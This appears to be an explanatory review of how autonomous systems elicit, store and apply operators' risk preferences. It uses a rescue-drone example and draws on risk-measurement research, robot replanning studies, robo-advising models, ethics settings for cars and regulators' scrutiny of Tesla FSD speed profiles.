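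The simulated user was also more consistent than a person, because its hidden formula gave the same plan the same score every time. Ceyhan cites 1997 work by Korhonen and Wallenius, who reported that people return to alternatives they have rejected, make mistakes and discover their preferences as they go. The plan they end up with can depend on where they started and which plans they saw on the way. This form of anchoring can affect sliders as well as conversations, because a slider also needs a starting position. One way to check for it is to have the same operator start from two different routes on different days and see whether the final settings agree.

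### Risk questionnaires and lottery tasks

Another approach is to measure the operator's attitude to risk instead of asking about the flight. The operator answers questions about risk or chooses between small gambles, and the software turns the result into a setting. This works only if the result is stable and relevant to the decisions the system will make.

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error.

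| Kind of measure | Example | Average reliability | Range across areas of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) |
| Reported behaviour | Number of days or drinks in a week | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) to 0.91 (smoking) |
| Behavioural task | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) |

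A reliability of 0.25 is very low for setting up a machine. If an operator's score on a lottery task is one standard deviation bolder than average, the best estimate of the lasting difference is only a quarter of a standard deviation. The rest is probably noise that would disappear if the operator took the test again. Simple questions do better than tasks in which people make choices. A general question about risk lets people sum up years of experience, while a lottery task records a few decisions about an unfamiliar game.

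Different measures also give different results for the same person. Bagaïni and colleagues found little agreement between measures and doubt that they capture the same thing. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, start from evidence that people's measured preference for risk changes considerably with the method. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* cites a comparison of six methods in which 88% of people switched between avoiding and seeking risk at least once. Many operators whose preferences hadn't changed could therefore appear to go from cautious to bold if the drone's designers replaced one lottery task with another.

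Questionnaires also seem to predict behaviour better than tasks do. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks* describes research on about 1,500 people in which questionnaire scores tracked the reported frequency of risky behaviour more closely than task performance did. Combining many measures makes the result more stable. In *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, a general factor drawn from 39 measures had a correlation of 0.85 between two tests six months apart, higher than that of any behavioural task. Operators won't complete 39 measures before launching a drone, but they might complete several during training.

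Even a stable risk score may predict little about behaviour. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (Asp, Abed and Millroth, 2026) surveyed 760 people about their habits, personality and attitudes to risk. General risk preference was related to risky behaviour on its own, but it stopped being a useful predictor once the analysis included other traits, above all impulsivity and sensation seeking. Attitudes to health risks and social risks remained useful. The study compares self-reported attitudes with self-reported behaviour from a single survey, but it suggests that asking about a particular kind of risk is more useful than asking about risk in general.

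Part of the difficulty is that "risk" has more than one meaning. *Three gaps and what they may mean for risk preference* (Hertwig, Wulff and Mata, 2018) explains that economists often mean how widely payoffs vary, while psychologists often mean behaviour that could lead to loss or harm. An investor who accepts large swings in the hope of a higher return is taking a risk in the economists' sense. The drone's operator mostly faces risk in the psychologists' sense, and the harm falls on somebody else. The research above does not show that a person who gambles freely with their own money would also accept an 8% chance of dropping a drone on a stranger.

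Investment services nevertheless use such questionnaires on a large scale. According to Dynamic Planner's *15 Question Attitude to Risk Questionnaire Due Diligence* (2024), more than 310,000 clients a year complete the company's questionnaire, which psychologists and finance researchers at Henley Business School developed and tested on samples of over 800 and then 1,000 people. The client count is the company's own figure and does not measure how well the resulting investments suit the clients. Automated services, often called robo-advisers, turn the answers into a portfolio with little or no human review. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) reports that these services follow no common standard for assessing risk preferences and that their methods can be simplistic. It also describes a tension between saving the client's time and asking enough to understand the client's position.

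The content of the questions matters as much as their number. Lai and Chow (2023), in *An Evaluation of Robo-Advisor Risk Assessment Questionnaires in Selected Asia Pacific Economies*, sorted the questions of 30 robo-advisers into those about risk tolerance and those about risk capacity, which is how much loss a client can afford, and found more about tolerance. A retired person with few savings may enjoy taking risks but be unable to recover from a bad year. For the rescue service, capacity depends on facts such as whether a second drone is ready and how soon a helicopter could reach the hiker. Neither depends on the operator's temperament, and the planner can look both up without asking anyone.

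## Applying the setting as conditions change

Conditions often change after an operator enters a setting, and the system then has to apply that setting to a new choice. In a loop, it stores the setting, plans again when something changes, checks whether the current plan still fits, and then acts, reports to the operator or asks a question. How the system stores the setting matters, because two stored settings that give the drone the same route now can give it different routes when conditions change.

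### The routes in a strong wind

Suppose, just before take-off, wind doubles every crash probability but leaves flight times unchanged. Route B now crashes in 6% of flights, so the hiker's chance of survival is 0.94 × 0.79 + 0.06 × 0.40 ≈ 76.7%.

| Route | Crash probability, calm | Crash probability, wind | Survival, calm | Survival, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 16% | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| B | 3% | 6% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
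| C | 0.5% | 1% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| D | 4% | 8% | 71.7% | 70.4% |
| E | 2% | 4% | 71.4% | 70.7% |

B still dominates D. An operator who was content with B in calm weather might have left any of these settings in the system:

| Stored setting | Route in calm weather | Route in the wind |
|---|---|---|
| Crash probability of at most 5%, then best survival | B | E |
| λ = 1 | B | B |
| λ = 2 | B | C |
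| λ somewhere between 0.71 and 3.19 | B | B or C |

The limit now excludes B and selects E, which offers slightly better survival than C. With a weight, the break-even point between B and C has moved to (0.7666 − 0.6970) / (0.06 − 0.01) = 1.39. If the only evidence about λ is that the operator once chose B from the list, λ could lie on either side of that point, so the system has to ask the operator. No weight selects E. A limit and a weight that both fit the operator's first choice therefore now select different routes, and watching more calm flights with the same five routes would not have revealed the difference.

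The limit selects E, but the operator may not like that choice. Flying E instead of B lowers the hiker's chance of survival by 5.9 points to avoid two points of crash risk, which is worthwhile only if a crash is worse than about three deaths. Flying E instead of C accepts three more points of crash risk for one point of survival, which is worthwhile only if a crash is less bad than about a third of a death. If the 5% is an employer's rule, the operator will take E anyway. An operator who chose 5% as a round number somewhat above B's 3% would probably rather fly B and exceed the limit by a point. The system should therefore store, along with the number, whether the limit is strict and what the options looked like when the operator set it.

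A workable rule for the last step is for the system to act without comment if the setting still selects the same route at about the same risk, and to report if it clearly selects another. The system should ask the operator if the setting doesn't clearly select one route, if no route satisfies it, or if obeying it now means giving up much more than when the operator entered it. For the 5% limit, the message might read: "Wind has doubled the crash risks. Your limit now selects E, with 40 crashes in 1,000 flights and 707 survivors. B would have 60 crashes and 767 survivors." If both routes begin along the same valley, the drone can set off while the operator decides.

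Gusts can also make the selection flip back and forth between B and E. If the wind raised the risks by two thirds, B's risk would be exactly 5%, and every small change in the forecast could switch the selection. Thermostats avoid this problem by switching on and off at slightly different temperatures. The drone's planner could likewise leave B when its risk reaches 5% and return only when it falls to 4.5%, though this makes the operator's limit a little stricter than the number on the screen.

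### When to prompt the operator

In *When does a Human Replan?*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2018) extended their adverb palette to a robot that keeps planning while it moves. The planner can produce a new path in under two seconds. At each prompt, the map shows the current path as a dashed line and the new one as a solid line, and the operator presses a button to stay or switch. A row of coloured arrows shows how far the path's mixture of objectives has drifted since the start.

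They propose three events that would make the system prompt the operator, and a fourth that the operator starts.

| Trigger | What sets it off | The rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A fixed interval has passed | A prompt every few minutes, even if nothing has changed |
| Change in intent | The current path no longer matches the stored mixture | Wind pushes B over the limit |
| Different way round | The new path passes obstacles on the other side | The new route goes round the far side of the mountain |
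| Operator | The operator pauses the robot | The operator hears that a crowd has gathered under the route |

The third trigger can help even when the two paths have identical scores, because the operator may know something about the other side of the mountain that the planner doesn't measure. To avoid irritating people, Shaikh and Goodrich plan to have a timed prompt come between any two prompts of the second and third kinds. If timed prompts come every five minutes, the operator might not be told about a second rise in the wind for nearly five minutes of a 16-minute flight, so an exception for large changes in risk seems necessary.

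The stay-or-switch choice works when the old path no longer fits the setting and the new one does. It works less well when neither fits, a case that Shaikh and Goodrich also list. An operator with a 0.5% limit could fly C in calm weather, but in the wind C is at 1% and every other route is worse. The operator then has to decide whether to relax the limit or keep the drone on the ground, and two buttons that compare paths would hide that decision. The paper supports its proposal with the laboratory's own simulations. A user study is still to come, so the paper doesn't show which prompts operators find useful.

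### Measuring whether a path still fits

The second trigger needs a measure of mismatch. The 2018 design used cosine similarity, which it also used to match paths to settings on the palette. Two years later, Shaikh and Goodrich described a flaw in this measure in *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent*. In their example, the operator cares a great deal about speed (0.9) and a little about stealth (0.1), and the robot starts on a path with exactly those scores. The enemies then move away. The last column below is derived from the scores in the paper.

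| Moment | Stealth | Speed | Cosine similarity to the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| First check | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Second check | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Later | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The path is now much stealthier and just as fast, but the similarity has fallen because the formula compares only proportions. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would interrupt the operator because conditions had improved.

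Their replacement, the intent threshold margin, treats the setting as a list of minimum demands and measures how far the operator would have to lower them before the path met them all. If Iₖ is the demand for objective k and pₖ is the path's score, the margin is the smallest m for which

pₖ ≥ (1 − m) Iₖ for every objective k.

The stealthier path meets both demands, so its margin is zero and no prompt appears. If its speed fell to 0.72, the margin would be 20%. (The software raises m in steps of 15 percentage points, so it would report 30%.)

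To test the measure, Shaikh and Goodrich asked people on Mechanical Turk to rank four paths on each of nine maps by how well they matched an instruction such as "go quickly", and analysed 47 people's answers. The average ranks correlated at 0.91 with the new measure's ranks, although individuals agreed with it less closely. The typical participant always put the predicted best path first, and disagreement was mostly about the others. But cosine similarity gave the same rankings as the new measure on eight of the nine maps, so the experiment can't show that the new measure is better. The maps were also static. The case for the replacement rests on the argument about improving conditions, which is convincing, but no participant said at what margin they would want an interruption.

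Checking only whether the current route meets the minimum demands can also miss a better route. Suppose the current route is B, and the wind drops and halves the original crash probabilities. B is then at 1.5%, well within a 5% limit. But A is now at 4%, also within the limit, and its survival rate is 83.2%, compared with 78.4% for B. A system that replans only when its current route exceeds the limit would stay on B, with a survival rate 4.8 percentage points lower. The system also has to compare routes when conditions improve, and prompt the operator when a better one becomes available.

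### Learning the setting from choices and corrections

The system can refine its estimate of the operator's preferences from the operator's actions instead of asking again whenever conditions change. *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) describes a self-driving taxi network that records when passengers accept a longer ride to reach a better-rated destination, and an investment program that learns from the trades its client makes by hand. In the paper's model, the machine has a separate risk tolerance for being wrong about the person. The designers can have the machine serve the average person as well as possible, or serve a chosen percentage of people well.

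Corrections tell a system more than choices from a list, because the person shows what should change. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, use the example of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot doesn't know whether it may pass over the user's laptop or across a nearby table, and the user pushes the arm away from the laptop. The standard method at the time updated the weights after each correction:

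new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the original path).

Here the features measure how much the path passes over each object, and α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the push reduces the laptop feature by 0.4 and, because the table is nearby, the table feature by 0.3. With α = 0.5, the laptop weight falls by 0.20 and the table weight by 0.15. The robot now avoids both, although the user may have wanted it to cross the table.

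Losey and O'Malley's remedy is to track the uncertainty in each weight with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter also allows for preferences that shift a little between corrections. While the robot is still learning, it seeks situations where a correction would be most informative, such as a starting position near the table. It learns nothing from a laptop far from its path, since the user has no reason to intervene. Once the corrections stop, the robot can act cautiously. For each weight, it considers its best estimate and the values one standard deviation above and below, then picks the path whose worst score across these cases is best. It then avoids the table because it is unsure how much the table matters to the user.

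In simulations, robots that tracked their uncertainty learned faster than those using the standard method. Choosing informative situations helped most when the robot already knew one preference well and the other poorly. Losey and O'Malley simulated the users too, but deliberately made the users' corrections imperfect.

If the drone's system followed the same cautious rule in the wind, it would choose route C. Across the possible range of λ, 0.71 to 3.19, every route scores worst at 3.19, where C scores 0.67, B and E score 0.58, and A scores 0.27. Following the rule amounts to assuming that a crash is as bad as the evidence allows. That protects the drone and the people underneath, but the hiker's chance of survival is seven points lower than with B. Being cautious about an unknown preference still favours one party over another, and the designers should choose that party deliberately.

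More recent work tries to make the system's questions more useful. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) shows a person two robot movements that differ in the features the robot is least sure about, and asks which is better. However, *Improving through Interaction* (2026) explains that the most informative comparisons are between options the robot rates about equally, whether or not they are good. These comparisons can discourage users, who may see no improvement in the robot's suggestions even as its estimate of their preferences becomes more accurate.

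### Choices that apply only once

All these methods can treat a temporary reason as a lasting preference. For example, the operator may have picked C only because a sports day was being held under route B. If the software then flies C on the next 20 calm missions, on average it will prevent half a crash but lead to about 1.6 additional deaths.

A system can guard against this by allowing for reasons it can't see. Suppose one operator in ten really is cautious enough to prefer C every time, and the rest choose it on 5% of flights for local reasons. After one choice of C, the probability that the operator is a cautious one is

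0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.69.

After a second choice of C, it is 98%, but only if the two choices had separate causes. If the sports day lasts all week, five choices of C are hardly more informative than one. The system could let an inferred setting expire after a few days, or it could ask after landing, when a question no longer delays the medicine, whether the choice should apply to later flights.

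A study of in-car assistants found signs that preferences can depend on the trip. In *ProVoice*, Susak, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 people drive the same virtual-reality route 28 times while an assistant offered to redirect them to a parking space. After each drive, they rated the assistant for mental demand, predictability and usefulness, and an optimization program used the ratings to choose the assistant's next version. The program adjusted the dashboard lighting, the volume of the alert and the visibility of a symbol. In one half of the session, it also adjusted the assistant's level of autonomy, which ranged from leaving everything to the driver to acting alone. In the other half, answers to a personality questionnaire determined that level in advance.

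Ratings improved in both halves. With the questionnaire, ratings for predictability and usefulness were high from the start, while those for the other version took several drives to reach the same level. Matching the assistant to each driver may explain this difference, but a single sensible default might have done nearly as well. The questionnaire put 14 of the 19 people at the same level, at which the assistant acts unless the driver objects, and the other five one level lower. Susak and colleagues also had no control drives with randomly chosen versions, and people may have given better ratings simply because they knew the road by then.

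The interviews are more directly relevant to one-off choices. One participant pointed out that an assistant that picks the best parking space might overlook a driver's wish for free street parking. Another driver might want to stop right outside the building. These preferences apply to a particular journey, and a system that averaged them into a lasting profile would serve some journeys badly. Susak and colleagues suggest that the level of autonomy should also vary with the traffic, and that the system should ask questions only at moments such as waiting at a red light.

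### How often to ask

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what the answer might change and what it costs to get. In the wind, the drone's system has to choose between B and C without knowing where λ lies between 0.71 and 3.19. If all values in that range are equally likely, their average is 1.95, so C is the better choice without an answer. Asking would change the choice to B about 27% of the time, and in those cases the average benefit would be worth 1.7 points of survival. The value of the question is therefore

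0.27 × 1.7 = 0.46 points of survival.

Each minute of delay lowers the hiker's chance of survival by nearly one point, so asking the question is worthwhile only if the operator answers within about 28 seconds. Asking it before the shift would not have reduced the hiker's chance at all. If the operator had said yes to the earlier question about giving up two points of survival for one point of crash risk, that would have decided the choice in favour of C, but a no would have left both routes possible.

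Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply this reasoning to a robot that has dropped or failed to find an object and has to identify the cause before trying again. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

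acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p.

The robot should ask if p is below about 0.59. If the penalty for a question is 1 unit, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. The robot therefore needs an accurate value of p, which its software may not supply. Pathak and Krishna tested six vision-language models in a simulator and found that the models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. The models also asked about as often when the penalty for a question was four times as large. They conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties. A script answered the questions, so the experiment did not measure how much an interruption burdens a person.

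The burden of an interruption probably depends on how recently the last one came. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) assigns a high penalty to a new question just after it has asked one, then lowers the penalty steadily to a minimum. The person's patience also matters. In a small theoretical example in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot should carry out an impatient person's order at once but ask a patient person for confirmation, and ask more often the more patient the person is. Another option is to let the operator choose the rate. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) did this in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* with a dial that set the interval between prompts.

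These rules account for the time or attention a question takes, but a question can also do harm by producing a worse answer than the one already stored. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) presents a mathematical model of how often an automated investment adviser should consult its client about risk. A client's real aversion to risk changes with age, income and the economy, so an adviser that rarely asks works from outdated information. But recent returns also affect clients' answers, and they may report less aversion to risk than they really have after a good month and more after a bad one. Market ups and downs tend to average out over longer periods, so answers are less distorted when the adviser asks less often.

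Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou model the gap between a client's real risk aversion and the adviser's estimate of it. They prove that, for a given amount of bias, exactly one consultation frequency minimizes this gap. That frequency is lower for clients who react more strongly to the market and higher for clients whose personal circumstances change faster.

A much simpler formula shows why. Suppose the error from outdated information grows in proportion to the interval T between consultations, and the error from market mood shrinks as T grows:

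total error = aT + b/T, which is smallest at T = √(b/a).

With a = 1 and b = 9, the best interval is three months and the total error is 6. If the client's bias is four times as strong, b is 36 and the best interval is six months. If instead the client's circumstances change four times as fast, a is 4 and the best interval is six weeks. The smallest possible error doubles to 12 in both cases. This agrees with another result of the full model, that the adviser can fit its strategy most closely to clients with little bias and stable circumstances.

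The paper tests none of this on real clients, but it cites the investment firm Wealthfront, which allowed one change of risk score a month and encouraged people who tried to make more than three in a year to find another manager. In a related model from *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019), the adviser learns from the client's portfolio choices and weighs the cost of requesting a choice against the risk of trading on an old estimate.

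The investment model also raises the question of whether an adviser should follow a client's latest answer. Clients tend to want fewer shares in a downturn, although the research behind the model suggests that shares then offer a better return for their risk. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou suggest a middle course, in which the adviser keeps the portfolio's proportions steady through good times and bad. For the rescue service, the nearest equivalent to a downturn is the day after a crash. An operator asked for a new limit then might well choose 1%, which selects C, although one crash in dozens of flights on route B is about what would be expected at a 3% risk. It would be sensible for the interface to show the operator the expected crash rate, and to ask again a few weeks later before treating the new limit as permanent.

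## Choosing the default and the limits on adjustment

Every adjustable setting needs a starting value, a permitted range and a rule for how long a change lasts. The starting value applies unless the operator changes it, and the range limits the harm a careless or unusual choice can do. For example, an operator who lowers the crash limit to 1% the day after a crash is changing a value that somebody else chose, and can enter 1% only because the designers allow it.

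### Choosing a starting value

Designers rarely know what each operator would choose, but they can work out how far each default would fall short of the best choice under different views of how bad a crash is, and pick the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. For the rescue drone, suppose that reasonable people put λ, the weight on a crash, anywhere between 0 and 5. The table shows how far each route falls short of the best route at a given λ, in points of survival.

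| Default route | Shortfall if λ = 0 | Shortfall if λ = 2 | Shortfall if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6.4 | 26.0 |
| B | 3.6 | 0 | 4.5 |
| E | 10.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| C | 11.6 | 3.0 | 0 |

Route B is never more than 4.5 points short, so it is a sensible default even if the designers don't know who the operators will be. A starting limit of 5% selects it in calm weather. But the choice of default depends on the range of operators' views. If λ could be as high as 10, B could fall 17 points short and C would be the better default.

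The default also has to cover cases where the operator doesn't answer. If the drone stays on the pad, the people under the flight path are safe, but the hiker gets no medicine and presumably has a chance of survival near the 40% that follows a crash. If the drone launches by route B after 30 seconds without an answer, the hiker's chance of survival is only about half a percentage point lower than if it had launched at once. For a car with an unresponsive driver, slowing to a stop is usually the better fallback, because nobody's life depends on the car's arrival.

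Some decisions leave no time to ask the operator, such as how to respond to the take-off fire warning that Inagaki described. This is a problem for prompts more than for settings, because an operator can enter a preference hours before the system has to apply it in half a second.

### How strongly people keep a preset value

The choice of default matters more if people tend to leave it alone. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted people's decisions by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). According to a Columbia Business School summary of the research, this means that when there are two options, a preselected option is chosen 27 percent more often. If the options are otherwise equally popular, that means about 63%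 of people choose an option when it is preselected and about 37% when the other one is.

If an effect of this size applied to drone operators choosing between A and C, changing the default from A to C would change the route on about 27 flights in 100. Across those flights, there would be on average about two fewer crashes and three more deaths among the hikers.

The 58 studies varied widely around this average. Most found a positive effect, several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), about 98% of the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance, and the study characteristics that Jachimowicz and colleagues examined explained only 6.7% of it. The paper points to failed defaults in vaccination, organ donation and financial decisions, and suggests that decision time is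 a neglected factor. If so, a default might affect the same operator differently in an emergency than in a quiet hour before the shift.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults influence choices more when people see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. An operator may well assume that engineers chose the 5% default through careful testing. If they chose it because it is a round number, they should probably say so on the screen.

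Publication bias could make all these figures too high. Small studies produce erratic results, and if journals mainly publish the impressive ones, the published average exceeds the true effect. The sharpest dispute concerns nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave the options the same. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) reported an average effect of d = 0.43, with larger effects for defaults than for most other nudges. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and found an average of 0.04. It left open whether nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, work on average, and noted that some nudges might be effective even if the overall average is near zero. *Nudging* (Beshears and Kosowsky), a separate review of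 174 articles, found that nudges that automate part of a decision had effects 0.193 larger than other nudges. That fits the idea that defaults are among the stronger nudges, though publication bias may affect this comparison too.

None of these studies is about people who direct autonomous machines, so 0.68 is better treated as a reason to measure the effect than as a forecast. A rescue service could give half its operators a starting limit of 3% and the other half 4.5%. Both values select B in calm weather, so no hiker would be worse off on the first day. If the two groups still had different limits after a few months, the starting values would be the likely cause. A low rate of changes would not show approval, because operators who never open the settings page leave the same record as operators who considered the starting limit and agreed with it.

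### Risk to the operator and risk to others

The case for free adjustment is strongest when the person who chooses also bears the consequences, and the drone's operator bears almost none of them. Both ends of the permitted range therefore protect other people. A 5% ceiling on the crash limit protects the people below by ruling out route A. A floor protects the hiker from an operator who enters 1%, which selects the slow route C, or 0.4%, which grounds the drone. Caution about the drone is also a risk when a patient is waiting, though designers tend to think the cautious end needs no limit. The service could reasonably require a second person's approval for a crash limit below 3% as well as for one above 5%.

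The range can reasonably vary with an operator's competence. An operator in their first week might be allowed to choose only between B and C, while an experienced one could use the whole range. Training makes people better at judging a risk but gives them no more right to impose it on strangers, so the range should widen much less with training where others bear the harm.

### Ethics settings for cars

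Philosophers and lawyers have debated this most directly for crashes that an automated car can no longer avoid. One proposal is that manufacturers should program in advance whose life the car sacrifices. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explore giving passengers that task, and its burden, instead. Passengers would use a knob to choose between moral approaches ranging from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The manufacturer would offer the choice and make sure that the car carries it out.

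Such a knob could set a weight w on the passenger's life, with everyone else's life given a weight of 1. At w = 1, the car would sacrifice its one passenger to save two pedestrians. At w = 3, it would do so only to save four or more, and at w = 0 it would always protect the people outside. The argument for letting the passenger choose w is that reasonable people disagree about the right value, and that human drivers already make this choice, even if they make it in a hurry.

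The main argument against personal settings is that they would most likely lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Gogoll and Müller (2017) make this argument and conclude that a mandatory setting is in people's own interest, even though most people say they wouldn't use a car that might sacrifice them.

For example, suppose everyone has a car and rides in it alone, and each car has the same small chance of facing a choice between killing its passenger and killing two people outside. Everyone is equally likely to be one of those two people. The table gives one person's risk of death as a multiple of that chance.

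| | Everyone else's car protects its passenger | Everyone else's car minimises deaths |
|---|---|---|
| My car protects me | 2 | 0 |
| My car minimises deaths | 3 | 1 |

Each owner lowers their own risk by one unit if their car protects them, whatever other owners choose. If all owners choose self-protection, each faces a risk of 2 units, but a rule that made all cars minimise deaths would lower it to 1.

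The argument holds only if people choose selfishly and are in similar positions. A child who walks to school and never rides in a car has no knob to turn and can only be one of the two people outside. Counting such people strengthens the case against personal settings, but differences in position also mean that someone who is nearly always in a car and rarely on foot may be worse off under a mandatory setting. A defender of the knob can reply that the law could change the incentives and leave the choice open. If passengers had to pay a higher insurance premium for a self-protecting setting, and the extra cost outweighed one unit of risk, that setting would no longer be the better choice for a selfish passenger.

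Mandatory settings may also deter people from buying automated cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed Americans online and found that most approved of cars that sacrifice a passenger to save more people. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the median stated likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without a regulation requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one. If automated cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that keeps people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents. Nobody could yet buy these cars when the survey was done, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

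*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both positions. It presents a trilemma between personal settings, mandatory settings and no settings, argues against the first two on grounds of duty and of overall welfare, and defends the third as the only plausible solution. But a car without an ethics setting still does something in a crash. If it brakes hard and stays in its lane, that is a fixed default with a predictable pattern of victims, even if nobody chose the pattern by comparing lives. The real disagreement may be over whether the absence of that comparison matters morally.

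A middle position is to let passengers set the knob to any w from 0 to 1, and so accept more risk for themselves, but not above 1, which would shift risk to others. This removes the prisoner's dilemma, because the selfish settings are no longer available. The law may narrow the range further. Since 2021, German law has forbidden autonomous cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics, so a knob sold there could not have a setting that favours the young.

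### Speed profiles and rolling stops

Crashes that force such a choice are presumably rare, but every journey requires a choice of speed, and drivers can already buy cars that let them adjust how aggressively the software drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In late 2024 it had three driving profiles, which Visconti describes in *Tesla FSD update makes speed profiles available on more roads*. "Chill" keeps to slower lanes and mostly avoids changing lanes to get ahead, "Hurry" drives faster and overtakes more, and "Standard" is in between.

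An earlier version of Tesla's driving profiles allowed rolling stops, which are illegal. The description of the "Assertive" profile said the car might perform them, meaning that it would pass a stop sign slowly without halting. According to Tesla's early 2022 recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), numbered 22V-037, the car could do this at up to 5.6 miles per hour at all-way stops if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After meetings with the regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function through a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, but other road users rely on cars to stop, and a driver's choice of profile doesn't exempt the car from that requirement.

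Limits on speed have been harder to settle. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max", with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", according to the release note reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. NHTSA said that it was asking Tesla for information about the profile and that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving and obeying traffic laws (Carrier Management, 2025).

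NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) records that the agency had already opened a wider investigation on 7 October, about nine days before the first drivers received Mad Max. The investigation covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports submitted under a standing order and 4 media reports. In it, NHTSA asks about red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and the warnings that drivers receive, but doesn't mention Mad Max or any other profile. For each incident, Tesla has to list the software version, the speed at the first warning and dozens of other details, but not the profile the driver had selected. Without the profile, nobody can tell whether the faster profiles run more red lights, though the vehicle logs that NHTSA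 also requested may include it.

Tesla missed the 19 January 2026 deadline to answer and asked for more time again in February, according to Electrek (2026). In March, NHTSA (2026) gave it until 13 April to answer a question about changes to the software.

The new profiles also changed what drivers could control. In a complaint to NHTSA, copied in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025), an owner objects that drivers could previously cap the car's speed at a percentage above the posted limit, such as 10% or 15%, but no longer could in the Standard profile. Another owner complains in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695535* (2025) that drivers can't see the profiles' limits. Nobody has verified these complaints, but a reviewer had to work out the limits by driving. In Teslarati's *Tesla tinkering with Speed Profiles on FSD v14.2.1 has gone too far*, he found that Hurry never went more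 than 10 miles per hour over the limit, while Mad Max kept pace with the surrounding traffic, which was often doing more than 80 in a 55 zone. He wanted all the profiles to follow traffic. That may well be safer on a motorway than driving far below the speed of other cars, but it makes the permitted range depend on how fast other people break the law. It is also odd to hold drivers fully responsible for a limit that they can't see or set.

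European regulators instead kept a numeric setting. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 with a speed margin that the driver could set as high as 50% above the limit. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, asked the EU to reject this function. ETSC argued that UN Regulation 171 forbids such systems to let drivers set a default offset above the speed limit, according to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*. Germany made a cap of 10% a condition of its support. On 3 November, RDW approved a version in which the margin is at most 10% and returns to zero every time the car starts, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). In a 30 km/h zone, the highest setting now allows 33 km/h instead of 45. Collision energy grows with the square of the speed, so a collision at the highest setting now has 1.21 times the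 energy of one at the limit, instead of 2.25 times.

The return to zero is at least as interesting as the cap, because a driver who wants the extra 10% has to ask for it on every journey. Any tendency to keep preset values therefore now favours the speed limit. Designers of software agents with selectable permission modes also have to decide whether a choice should outlast the task it was made for. Ten European countries had accepted the system by December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for member states to vote on approval for the whole EU.

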